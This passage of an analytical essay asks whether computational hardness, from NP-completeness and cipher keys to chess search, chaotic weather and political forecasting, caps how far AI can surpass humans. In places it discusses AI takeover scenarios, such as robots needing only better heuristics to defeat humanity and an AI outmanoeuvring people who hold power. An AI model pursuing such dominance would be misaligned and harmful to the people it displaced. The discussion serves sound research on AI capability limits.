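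Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, adds that even exponential growth in computing power can't keep up with a computational requirement that grows faster than exponentially. Some problems are also undecidable, which means that no program, however fast, can answer them correctly for every input. One example is determining whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop running. Walsh grants that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, and that AI mostly relies on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that tend to work but aren't guaranteed to. But he thinks heuristics have limits too, and that a superhuman intelligence will still be unable to solve some classes of problem well, even approximately.

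Keith Adams, who was involved in starting Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, makes the most general version of the argument. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, objects that forecasts of godlike AI depend on the word "intelligence", which nobody has defined well enough to prove anything about. Hardness does have a definition, and it is a property of a problem regardless of the machine or method, so a result about hardness applies to every possible solver, including ones that use algorithms nobody has thought of yet. Adams expects hard problems to turn up often enough in ordinary life to constrain an AI, just as they constrain us. He would also like people to build barriers from hard problems deliberately, as cryptographers do.

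If a problem is hard in Adams's sense, even a very clever AI cannot find an algorithm that avoids the steep growth in running time, because none exists. On a task that takes 2^n steps, a million-fold advantage increases the n it can handle by only about 20.

### What NP-hardness means

Adams gives three examples of hard problems. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Satisfiability, or SAT, is 3-SAT without the limit of three variables per condition. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag with a weight limit.

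When any of these problems is put as a yes-or-no question, a proposed solution is easy to check. If someone produces a tour and claims it is under 10,000 kilometres, we can add up the distances. NP is the class of problems whose solutions we can check in polynomial time, and P is the class of problems we can solve in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are the same is a famous open question. If they are, every problem whose solutions are easy to check also has a fast method for finding them.

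A problem in NP is NP-complete if it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. SAT is one example. One can write the rules of a Sudoku puzzle as a list of logical conditions, so a fast method for SAT would also solve Sudoku quickly. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed independently in the early 1970s that every problem in NP can be translated into SAT in this way with only a polynomial increase in size, so a fast method for SAT would be a fast method for all of them. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, whether or not it belongs to NP itself. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard, for example, because a fast way to do it would also quickly determine whether a tour of under 10,000 kilometres exists, which is an NP-complete problem.

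Theorists have proved that if one of these problems can be solved efficiently, all of them can. The claim that no solver can handle them efficiently is a conjecture, as Adams acknowledges. Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists assume in their work that P and NP differ, and that they have also found deep obstacles to proving it. The assumption is very safe by the standards of the field, though the Exponential Time Hypothesis was also widely believed until AI models produced their claimed refutations.

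A proof that P and NP differ would show that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of SAT, but the running time could still grow more slowly than 2^n, as it does in the new 3-SAT algorithms. The proof would not show at what size the problem becomes impractical, how hard typical instances are, or whether an answer within one per cent of the best is easy to find. If P and NP turned out to be equal, a polynomial-time algorithm might still take n^10000 steps and be useless in practice.

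If the method were truly fast, it would have enormous consequences. Aaronson recounts a 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann, in which Gödel considered a machine that could find any proof of length n in about n or n^2 steps. Gödel wrote that such a machine could do all of mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions except choosing the axioms.

In his reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy suggests that quantum computers, or machines nobody has invented yet, could avoid many of the limits. This looks doubtful for NP-complete problems. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson (2005) surveys proposals that range from quantum computers and soap bubbles to time travel, and doesn't believe any of them would solve NP-complete problems efficiently. Yampolskiy argues more convincingly that an AI doesn't have to decide undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, and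 that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

### Gwern's reconstruction

The critics move rather quickly from "some problems are hard" to "AI will not pull far ahead", and Gwern tries to fill in the missing steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are in difficult complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger ones than other agents do.
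4. Solving a slightly larger problem earns only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five premises are true, even the best AI will have only small effects. Gwern accepts the logic but considers each premise questionable or false.

The reconstruction is useful, but its conclusion is stronger than the critics need. Naam argues against a sudden runaway and applies the same reasoning to AIs that design better AIs, but he says that human-level digital minds would be "a big deal". Walsh thought in 2016 that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away. The critics don't need the premises about rewards to show only that an AI's lead over humans will grow slowly.

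*The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014), a friendly reply to Naam, compares the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several poorly known quantities. An argument with five premises is fragile in the same way. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, there would be only a 17 per cent chance that all five were true. But the case for a rapid takeoff also has several uncertain steps, so such calculations don't favour either side until someone justifies the probabilities.

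### Typical problems and approximate answers

Hardness theorems mostly concern the worst input of each size, which people rarely encounter. For SAT, the worst inputs can be much harder than the ones people usually need to solve.

A modern SAT solver avoids trying every setting of the variables. It picks a value for one variable, works out which other values follow, and continues until it reaches a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it identifies the choices responsible and adds a condition that rules out that combination. Engineers routinely use such solvers to check hardware and software. Gwern cites results from 2012 on planning problems that researchers had translated into SAT. One problem, from a test set about satellites, had 19.89 million variables and about 70 million conditions. Trying every setting would take a number of steps with about six million digits. The planner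 found a solution in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation.

It did so without ever taking back a guess, which suggests that the problem was easy despite its huge size. Much smaller problems can be far harder. Proving that a randomly generated 3-SAT problem with a little over four conditions per variable has no solution can be impractical even with fewer than a thousand variables.

Sometimes a problem is hard because of the method used to solve it. Aaronson describes a SAT formula that encodes whether 1,001 pigeons can fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. Anyone who can count sees that they cannot. The solvers he had in mind try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps, and theorists have proved that large classes of algorithms must do so. Making such a solver a million times faster would hardly help, because it lacks a method based on counting.

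The travelling salesman problem has a similar history. Gwern notes that researchers have found the shortest tour for problems of up to 85,900 cities, where the number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. They first solved an easier problem that permits impossible tours, such as ones that use half of one road and half of another. No real tour can be shorter than the solution to this easier problem. They then added conditions that exclude the impossible tours, splitting the problem into cases where necessary, until the best remaining solution was a real tour. The 85,900-city calculation still took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

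People who can accept a slightly longer tour can handle much bigger problems. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. They could know this without knowing the best route because the easier problem gives a minimum length for any tour. Their tour is about 7.5 million kilometres long, so the best route could be at most about 3,600 kilometres shorter.

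This example weakens the hardness argument, but it also suggests that superintelligence would add little to route planning. If people with ordinary computers can already get within 0.0474 per cent of the best answer, an AI with a million times their resources can beat them by no more than that. When approximation works well, neither the steep growth in computation needed for an exact answer nor a large advantage in intelligence matters much, unless the last fraction of a per cent is valuable.

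Walsh is right that approximation sometimes fails. In 3-SAT formulas where every condition involves three different variables, setting the variables at random satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. In the 1990s Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even slightly more than seven-eighths, including on formulas where all the conditions can be satisfied at once.

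How closely a fast method can approximate the best travelling salesman tour depends on which distances are allowed. If the distances between cities can be any numbers at all, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest one, unless P equals NP. But Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently showed in the 1990s that if the cities are points on a flat map, then for any percentage above zero, some polynomial-time method finds a tour within that percentage of the shortest. The problems delivery companies face are much closer to this second case.

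Gwern lists several other ways around a hardness result. One is to solve a narrower problem. Any method that sorts n items by comparing them in pairs needs about n log n comparisons, but a teacher sorting exam marks out of 100 can count how many students got each mark, which takes about n steps. Another is to change the task. A warehouse robot can do its job without navigating as well as a person if the owner puts lines or barcodes on the floor. Randomised methods, which accept a small chance of a wrong answer, are also faster on some problems, although most theorists doubt that randomness makes NP-hard problems easy.

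All this shows that a problem can be NP-hard without it being true that only small instances can be solved. It doesn't show how many important tasks have large instances that can be solved. Gwern's examples are mostly tasks that someone has already stated precisely, often because a method for them existed. Nobody knows whether planning a scientific programme is more like the satellite problem or a random 3-SAT formula.

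### What a speed advantage adds

If a task is hard on the inputs people meet in practice and requires an exact answer, a faster agent can solve only slightly larger problems than a slower one using the same method. For example, the best older 3-SAT algorithms with guaranteed running times take roughly 1.3^n steps, where n is the number of variables. On the hardest inputs, an agent that is a million times faster can therefore handle only about 53 more variables in the same time.

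Gwern objects that constant factors can matter. Carefully written code and special-purpose chips can make a program faster by several orders of magnitude, and a powerful agent can also get more computers. If this lets the agent handle problems two or ten times as large, he thinks the difference is hardly slight. That is a fair reply when costs are polynomial, but when they are exponential, constant factors can't produce such gains except at small problem sizes. For an algorithm that takes 1.3^n steps, going from 100 variables to 200 multiplies the work by about 250 billion.

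A better objection is that the agents need not use the same method. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson points out that if P and NP differ, the limitation might well apply to human brains as well as to computers. To defeat humanity, robots would only need to be smarter than us, with imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect ones we evolved, and wouldn't have to solve every NP problem efficiently.

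No theorem establishes how much human heuristics can be improved. It would be surprising if they couldn't be improved at all, since evolution didn't select our ancestors for proving theorems or designing chips. But a better heuristic is a qualitative advantage, so unless speed and scale are good at producing better heuristics, Aaronson's point doesn't support the view that they are enough. Finding better heuristics could itself be a hard problem, or a large number of fast workers could do it quickly.

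### Small gains and large rewards

The remaining premises concern how much extra problem-solving is worth, which complexity theory doesn't cover. Gwern's example is a shipping company that removes the last one or two per cent of inefficiency from its routes. If its profit margin is only a few per cent of revenue, the saving gives it a major advantage over its rivals. Small improvements matter even more in contests, where a slightly better player can win nearly every match.

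Small advantages can also build up. An investor who earns 8 per cent a year ends up 59 per cent richer after 50 years than one who earns 7 per cent, because each can reinvest the gains at the same rate of return. But if an AI reinvests its gains in solving harder problems, each round may require more resources than the last, and its advantage would then build up much more slowly.

Gwern's broadest example is the animal brain. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a human about 86 billion, or 113 times as many. Gwern thinks each added neuron brought diminishing returns. If each unit of ability required twice as many neurons as the one before, humans would be only about seven units ahead of cats, but that lead would have been enough to get humans to the moon.

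The comparison is loose, because elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, and much of what humans have achieved depends on language and on knowledge passed down over generations. Still, it shows that a short lead on a steep curve can have very large consequences if the extra units happen to include something like language. We can't work out from the curve whether the 20 extra units from a million-fold advantage would include anything comparable.

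### Protein structure as a test case

Naam listed protein folding among the problems that had stayed hard through decades of faster computers. AI has since made dramatic progress on it, so it is a good test case for how much we can infer from a hardness result.

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. A computer that checked a trillion of them every second would need more than 10^28 years to check them all.

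In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding a protein's best fold is NP-hard in a simplified model. The model treats a protein as a string of beads on a three-dimensional grid, where some of the beads repel water. The best fold puts as many water-repelling beads as possible next to one another.

In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 nevertheless predicted protein structures with a median score of 92.4 out of 100. Researchers regard a prediction that scores about 90 as comparable in accuracy to a laboratory measurement.

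AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without searching through the possible shapes. It first looks up related proteins in other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together from one species to another, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. A neural network, trained on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already measured, combines clues like this to predict where the atoms are.

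A worst-case theorem about a simplified model was a poor guide to whether people would get useful predictions. Predicting protein structure came within reach between 2014 and 2021, without computers becoming astronomically faster. Faster computers did help, since training the network took a lot of computing, but the main advance was a method that avoided the lengthy search.

The proteins in living things are probably easy instances of the folding problem, so AlphaFold's success does not mean that it solved an NP-hard problem. Many of these proteins fold in seconds or less, and natural selection tends to remove chains that keep getting stuck in the wrong shape, because they are usually useless to the organism. If someone encoded a difficult SAT problem in an artificial chain of amino acids, there is no reason to expect that AlphaFold, or the molecule itself, would find the best fold.

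The measured structures matter just as much. They came from about half a century of laboratory work, and without them a fast AI would have had to do the experiments or simulate the physics, which requires the large amount of computation that Naam described. AlphaFold's accuracy also drops for proteins with few known relatives, as we should expect if it relies heavily on the evolutionary record. It predicts only the finished structure. Naam's hard problems also included simulating a drug's effects on the body, and a protein's shape is only a small part of that.

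The AlphaFold result is therefore strong evidence against inferring AI's limits from NP-hardness alone. It is much weaker evidence that AI will find similar shortcuts in other fields, because few of them have both many easy instances and a large public archive of correct answers.

### Problems that are hard in practice too

In a Reddit discussion of Gwern's essay, a commenter called lazygraduatestudent, who reports studying complexity theory, argues that Gwern dismisses the theory too easily. The commenter accepts the usual objections about constant factors, worst cases and unproved assumptions. But the commenter says that many problems are hard in practice and that there are also theoretical reasons to expect them to be hard, as with breaking ciphers and predicting chaotic systems.

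Aaronson answers the worst-case objection by pointing out that, since at least the 1980s, theorists have also studied average-case hardness, the difficulty of inputs drawn at random from some distribution. Almost all of them believe that some NP problems are hard on average as well as in the worst case, and modern cryptography depends on this assumption.

For a few problems, including the discrete logarithm, there is a proof that random inputs are as hard as the worst ones. The discrete logarithm problem is to recover a secret exponent x from the remainder when g^x is divided by p, where p is a large prime and g is a suitable number. Suppose a fast method solves most random cases but fails on yours. You could pick a random number r, multiply your remainder by g^r, and take the remainder after dividing by p. That gives a random case whose answer is x + r (apart from a known wrap-around), so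 the method will probably solve it, and subtracting r gives you x. If it fails, you can try another r. A method that solves most cases can therefore be used to solve all of them, so if any case is hard, a large share of cases must be. It is not known whether any NP-complete problem has a similar property.

Average-case results always depend on the distribution of inputs, and Aaronson concedes that it is hard to define the instances that normally arise in practice. Another commenter in the Reddit discussion points out that cryptographers construct their problems to be unsolvable, and doubts that most natural problems are anywhere near as hard. In reply, lazygraduatestudent says that hard problems also arise naturally and that people can't always get around them. Gwern thinks an agent that cannot predict a system can often control it instead. None of them counts how often hard problems arise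 naturally, how often people get around them, or how often control can replace prediction, and it isn't obvious how anyone would.

Aaronson also seems right to put the burden of proof on people who expect a future AI to solve some apparently hard problem. Complexity theory is an imperfect guide to real problems, but that doesn't justify ignoring it when its conclusions are unwelcome. These people should be able to name the assumption they reject. They might think that the real instances have a helpful structure, that a rough answer is good enough, or that the conjecture about hardness is false. Saying that the AI will be very intelligent doesn't identify which assumption is wrong, and Adams is right to complain when people argue that way.

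### A ceiling, but not a bound on the gap

Knowing that a problem is hard isn't enough to predict how AI and humans will compare on it. Aaronson stresses that the problems theorists call intractable are generally at least as hard for humans as for computers. In the Reddit discussion, lazygraduatestudent gives the example of Go, where working out who would win from a random position if both sides played perfectly might be beyond a quantum computer the size of the galaxy. An AI can win at Go without doing this, because it only has to play better than its human opponent.

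Gwern replies that this leaves open the possibility that humans and AIs might end up roughly equal because both fail at hard tasks. Chess shows that they need not. Aaronson cites a proof that chess on an n-by-n board, with no limit on game length, is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Theorists have also proved, without relying on any conjecture, that such problems have no polynomial-time solution. The case for hardness is therefore even stronger for generalised chess than for SAT, yet a chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the best human players. Gwern observes that Myhrvold undermined his own argument by mentioning chess and Go as games that AI already played at a superhuman level.

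The theory does rule out an omnipotent AI. However fast an AI is, there will be ciphers it can't break by calculation and plans it can't prove to be the best. The Reddit commenter concludes that we should think of a superintelligence as a very fast human, not a god, and suggests that a person could understand its thinking if someone slowed it down by a factor of, say, a million. Gwern doubts even this, because a notepad can't replace another hundred billion neurons. Even if the commenter is right, a person would need a thousand years to follow one working day of the AI's thinking, as with Bostrom's emulation.

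To show that a hardness result limits AI's lead, one would need to show that some decisive ability is hard on the inputs that arise in practice, that approximate answers are not good enough, and that humans with their existing tools already come close to the best possible performance. No theorem in complexity theory could establish the last condition, because it is about people rather than computation.

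## Which abilities cost exponentially more to extend?

A few abilities take exponentially more computation to extend, even on the inputs people encounter in practice. Codebreaking is the clearest case, because cryptographers deliberately choose hard inputs.

### Breaking ciphers

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key, which is a string of bits. An attacker with no better method has to try the keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and a machine testing a trillion per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. A machine a million times faster would still need about ten trillion years, several hundred times the age of the universe, because a million is about 2^20 and the extra speed therefore offsets only about 20 of the key's 128 bits.

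The defender can cancel the attacker's advantage by adding 20 bits to the key, which takes very little extra computation. AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind, scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key therefore requires about 40 per cent more work from users and makes the attacker's search 2^128 times as long.

This arithmetic applies only to trying every key. Nobody has proved that there is no faster attack on AES or any other cipher in common use. Adams writes that serious people mostly don't worry that strong AI will make cryptography useless, a view that AI began to test in late 2026.

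On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography and said that unreleased Claude models had found the results. Lattice schemes hide a secret among the points of a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions, and cryptographers expect them to resist even quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) based two of its standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on lattices whose extra algebraic structure makes the schemes efficient. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, a Slovak news report, one of the papers gives a quantum algorithm for lattice problems that takes only quasi-polynomial time if the problems are scaled up in a certain way.

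The algorithm doesn't threaten any key in use. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that, at real key sizes, the algorithm is "dramatically slower than the methods that already exist". A group of independent cryptographers estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not break the smallest versions of the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, concludes that the result does not break lattice-based cryptography.

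The result matters more for the usual defence, which is to lengthen the key. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the cryptographers think security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly under that scaling than people had believed. For example, doubling n from 1,024 multiplies the attacker's work by 2^1024 if the work grows as 2^n, but by only about two million if it grows as the quasi-polynomial n^(log2 n).

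Other AI discoveries may be more practical. US security agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had found things affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies didn't name the systems (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Experts told Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*) that there was no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption. NIST (2026) remains confident in its newer standards but wants cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections urgently. That seems the right reaction, since it is a conjecture that even the best possible attack on a cipher takes exponential computation, and AI has become good at looking for better attacks.

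An attacker can also avoid the cipher. In the Reddit discussion with lazygraduatestudent, Gwern points out that intelligence agencies break into laptops and data centres instead of breaking encryption, and that an AI might recover a message from the sound of a keyboard. lazygraduatestudent replies that two people could use devices that only edit and encrypt text, so that an AI would need physical access to one of the devices. This would work, but hardly anyone communicates that way. Most people keep their keys on phones and computers that run a lot of other software, and a flaw in any of it may expose the keys.

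### Looking ahead in a game

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A ply is one move by one player, so checking every line two plies deep means looking at about 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions, and checking d plies deep means looking at about 35^d. A program running a million times faster can search log_35(1,000,000) ≈ 3.9 plies deeper in the same time, or about two more moves by each side. In Go, with about 250 legal moves, it can search about 2.5 plies deeper.

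Much of this work is unnecessary. If a move loses the queen to one particular reply, a program can usually reject it without examining the other 34 replies. Programmers call the systematic version of this alpha-beta pruning. In the ideal case, where the program always tries the best move first, it examines only about 35^(d/2) positions. A million-fold speed-up then adds about eight plies instead of four, but the number of positions still grows exponentially with depth.

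Strong programs also drop moves that merely look unpromising, at some risk of missing a good one. If a program could safely keep only two moves per position, a million-fold speed-up would add 20 plies. Choosing those two requires good judgement of positions, which a faster processor doesn't provide by itself. But a program can use a faster processor to play millions of practice games and learn that judgement from them.

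lazygraduatestudent suggests that a person with pencil and paper could beat a chess computer given, say, a million years, because people know how to enumerate strategies. At one position a second, a million years is enough for about 3 × 10^13 positions. That is less than nine plies of exhaustive search, which an ordinary program with good pruning covers in minutes. The person would need pruning and good judgement as well. This supports Gwern's reply that such a person would really be simulating a better player very slowly.

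### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting point grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, a forecaster has to halve the initial error to make the forecast useful for one more day, so measuring a million times more precisely adds about 20 days. In general, the same improvement adds about 20 doubling periods, however long each period is.

More computing power doesn't help once measurement error is the main problem. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that predictions far enough ahead become so uncertain that further computation is useless, and infers that there is a fundamental limit on intelligent decisions. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but replies that the existence of such limits doesn't show that humans are anywhere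 near them.

Weather is harder to predict than this simple model suggests, because errors grow faster at small scales. A gust lasts seconds, a thunderstorm an hour or so and a large storm system several days. An error about the gusts soon causes an error in the forecast of the thunderstorm, and that error later spoils the forecast of the storm system. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1969 that in such a system even a tiny initial error may leave only a finite period of useful prediction.

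In the standard theory of turbulence, errors in features half as large take about 0.63 times as long to spread to features of the next size up. For illustration, suppose errors in features 1,000 kilometres across take five days to spoil the whole forecast. Errors that start in features of 500 kilometres then take 5 + 3.15 days, those that start at 250 kilometres take 5 + 3.15 + 1.98 days, and so on. However many terms one adds, the total never exceeds

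5 / (1 − 0.63) = 13.5 days.

A forecaster whose errors started at a scale of eight kilometres could already forecast 13.2 of those days. Measuring a million times more finely, down to eight millimetres, would add about eight hours and require far more than a million times as many instruments, since they would have to cover an area. The real atmosphere is more complicated, but meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

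Since about 1980, weather forecasts have gained roughly one day of useful range per decade. The total gain of about four days came from computers that became well over a million times faster and satellites that greatly improved the measurements.

Machine learning has since made forecasts somewhat more accurate while using much less computing. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its GenCast model beat the leading physics-based system on 97 per cent of the measures it tested, and could produce a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that physics-based system, has also run its own machine-learned model since February 2025. These models are trained on decades of past weather, but their forecasts still start from imperfect observations of current conditions.

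Some researchers have used such models to question the two-week limit. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim reported in 2025 that GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, could make skilful forecasts more than 30 days ahead from slightly adjusted starting conditions. They calculated the adjustments using the weather that followed, so no forecaster could have made them in time. Tobias Selz and George Craig had found in 2023 that a similar model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, a flaw that would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The exact limit is therefore uncertain, but no one has shown that a forecaster can get past it with machine learning.

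People can often ask an easier question instead. Nobody can predict months ahead whether it will rain in London on a given July afternoon, but it's easy to see that July will probably be warmer than January. A farmer choosing what to plant may need only this kind of average.

### Learning in many dimensions

Suppose a baker tests how oven temperature affects the quality of a loaf by baking one at each of ten temperatures. Trying each temperature with ten baking times takes 100 loaves, and adding ten amounts of water takes 1,000. With d settings of ten values each, covering every combination takes 10^d loaves, so a million times as many loaves would cover only six more settings. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality in 1957.

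Extra data also barely improves accuracy when there are many settings. If the baker knows only that small changes in the settings cause small changes in the bread, the worst-case error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of loaves and d is the number of settings. With 100 settings, a million times as much data reduces this error by about 13 per cent. Mathematicians have proved that no learning method can do better than this on every relationship that fits the baker's assumption.

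Most relationships that people care about have more structure. A small colour photograph, 224 pixels on each side, is about 150,000 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2^150,000 possible pictures. Neural networks nevertheless learned to recognise a thousand kinds of object from about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture, so a network that uses such regularities needs far fewer examples.

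AI may be able to use structure that humans can't. The economics blog Noahpinion suggests that many parts of the world may follow "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain but simple enough for a machine to exploit. Its main example is language, which AI learned to produce fluently after researchers had failed for decades to write down the rules. If such regularities are common, more memory and data could give AI abilities that look qualitatively new, and the exponential curve would apply only where there is no structure at all.

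But a learner also needs to find out when it is wrong. Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who compared professions in which experience produces expertise with those in which it doesn't. Weather forecasters and chess masters do well because they face similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn the result. Intelligence analysts do badly because each case is different and they may never discover whether they were right. An AI could read every report analysts have written and still not know which ones were right.

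### Forecasting politics

In politics, the obstacle may be irreducible error, the part of a prediction error that no reasoner could remove with the available data. A million-fold advantage in computing power would not reduce this error, just as an infinitely fast computer couldn't predict a fair coin toss from earlier tosses.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think many important tasks are like this. On such tasks, they write, "human performance is essentially near that limit" (quoted in Noahpinion). They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

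People have placed the limit on forecasting too low before. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts predicted long-term political events no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the task was "simply impossible" (quoted by Sotala). Tetlock later ran tournaments with shorter-range questions, and his best participants, whom he called superforecasters, did better than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. In the first year, the superforecasters had an average error score of 0.25, against 0.37 for the other participants, where zero is perfect and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.5. Long-range forecasting may still be impossible, but skill clearly made a difference over periods of months.

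AI forecasters have roughly caught up with the best humans. In September 2026, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth.

Metaculus also compares a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots were 20 points a question behind in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 behind in spring 2026 and 0.26 behind that summer. If the two sides were equally good, a summer gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, finishing about 12 points behind the humans.

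The evidence from ForecastBench, another benchmark, is weaker. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the difference it describes is real. *Not So Fast* also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had almost disappeared by then.

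Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may be copying prediction markets. On one set of ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current market price before they answer, and forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found none that reliably beat the price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters didn't either, so we can't tell from these questions whether they or the AI systems add more information to the market price.

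Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because a tie isn't meaningful outperformance. But we would also see a tie for a while if AI were on its way past humans. The bots' improvement between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance, and they had little of the gap left to close. A clear and lasting lead over human teams would be strong evidence against the prediction, while several more years of near-ties would support it.

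Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* tries to estimate how far AI could surpass the best human forecasters if it improved on them by as much as earlier advances improved on their predecessors. One comparison uses the gain from simple statistical models to prediction markets, and another uses the gap between human and computer chess. If a market gives a 50 per cent chance to an event that will in fact happen, AI with these gains would give it 54 to 62 per cent on average. The essay notes that these figures depend on rough guesses, but puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70 per cent.

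A gain of 4 to 12 percentage points would help anyone who makes many decisions or bets, but it is much less than people usually expect when they picture a superintelligence that foresees how everyone will react to its plans.

In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen says that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week, which is 80 times as fast if the week is 40 hours. The forecaster thinks AI still has worse judgement than humans but makes up for it by researching almost every part of a question. If so, researching 80 times as fast has brought AI roughly level with human forecasters, and better judgement might add more than further speed would.

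AI also seems weaker at the questions that matter most for planning, which are about what will happen if the planner takes a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions, and that experts still considered them worse at these than top superforecasters.

### Controlling what one cannot predict

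Gwern suggests controlling what one can't predict, and gives John von Neumann's hopes of controlling the weather as an example. Control can require much less precision than prediction. If errors double every hour, predicting a system 20 hours ahead requires a starting measurement about a million times more precise than the forecast. Keeping the system on course for those 20 hours may require only a rough measurement and a small correction every hour. Similarly, a person can balance a broom on one hand by constantly correcting its tilt, without being able to predict where it would land if unsupported.

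To control a system, an agent must measure it often enough, push it hard enough, and know what each push will do. This is easy when balancing a broom and very hard with a hurricane. Between 1962 and 1983, the US government tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them, but the researchers couldn't distinguish any effect from the storms' natural changes. It is usually easier to simplify the part of the world that matters, for example by growing tomatoes in a greenhouse.

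People are harder to control because they respond, and some want the controller to fail. An opponent can create irreducible error on purpose by acting randomly. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses by rolling a die will break even on average against any opponent, however intelligent. Real conflicts rarely allow such a complete defence, but armies and poker players also randomize some of their choices.

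Control also requires power. A central bank doesn't need to forecast its next interest rate, because it sets the rate. An AI that held similar positions throughout society could make many of its predictions come true, but it would already have the influence that its superior abilities were supposed to gain. Gwern's reply is strong for machines, buildings and other things an agent owns, but much weaker as an explanation of how an AI without power would outmanoeuvre people who have it.

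Only some of the costs in this table rest on proof, and the proofs apply to particular methods or idealised problems.

| Ability | Cost curve | What a million-fold advantage buys | Status of the hardness | Known ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an n-bit key by trial | 2^n trials | 20 bits | Proved for trying every key; conjectured for the best attack on real ciphers | Find a flaw in the cipher; steal the key; break into the device |
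| Looking d plies ahead in chess | 35^d positions, or about 35^(d/2) with ideal pruning | 4 plies, or 8 | Proved for these search methods | Search selectively; judge positions better |
| Predicting a simple chaotic system for t doubling periods | 2^t times the precision | 20 periods | Proved for idealised systems | Correct the system as it runs; predict averages |
| Predicting daily weather | Steeper than exponential near a limit of about two weeks | A few days historically; perhaps hours near the limit | Observed, and derived in simplified models | Predict averages; build shelter |
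| Learning from d inputs without structure | About 10^d examples at ten values each | 6 more inputs | Proved for the worst relationships | Find and use structure |
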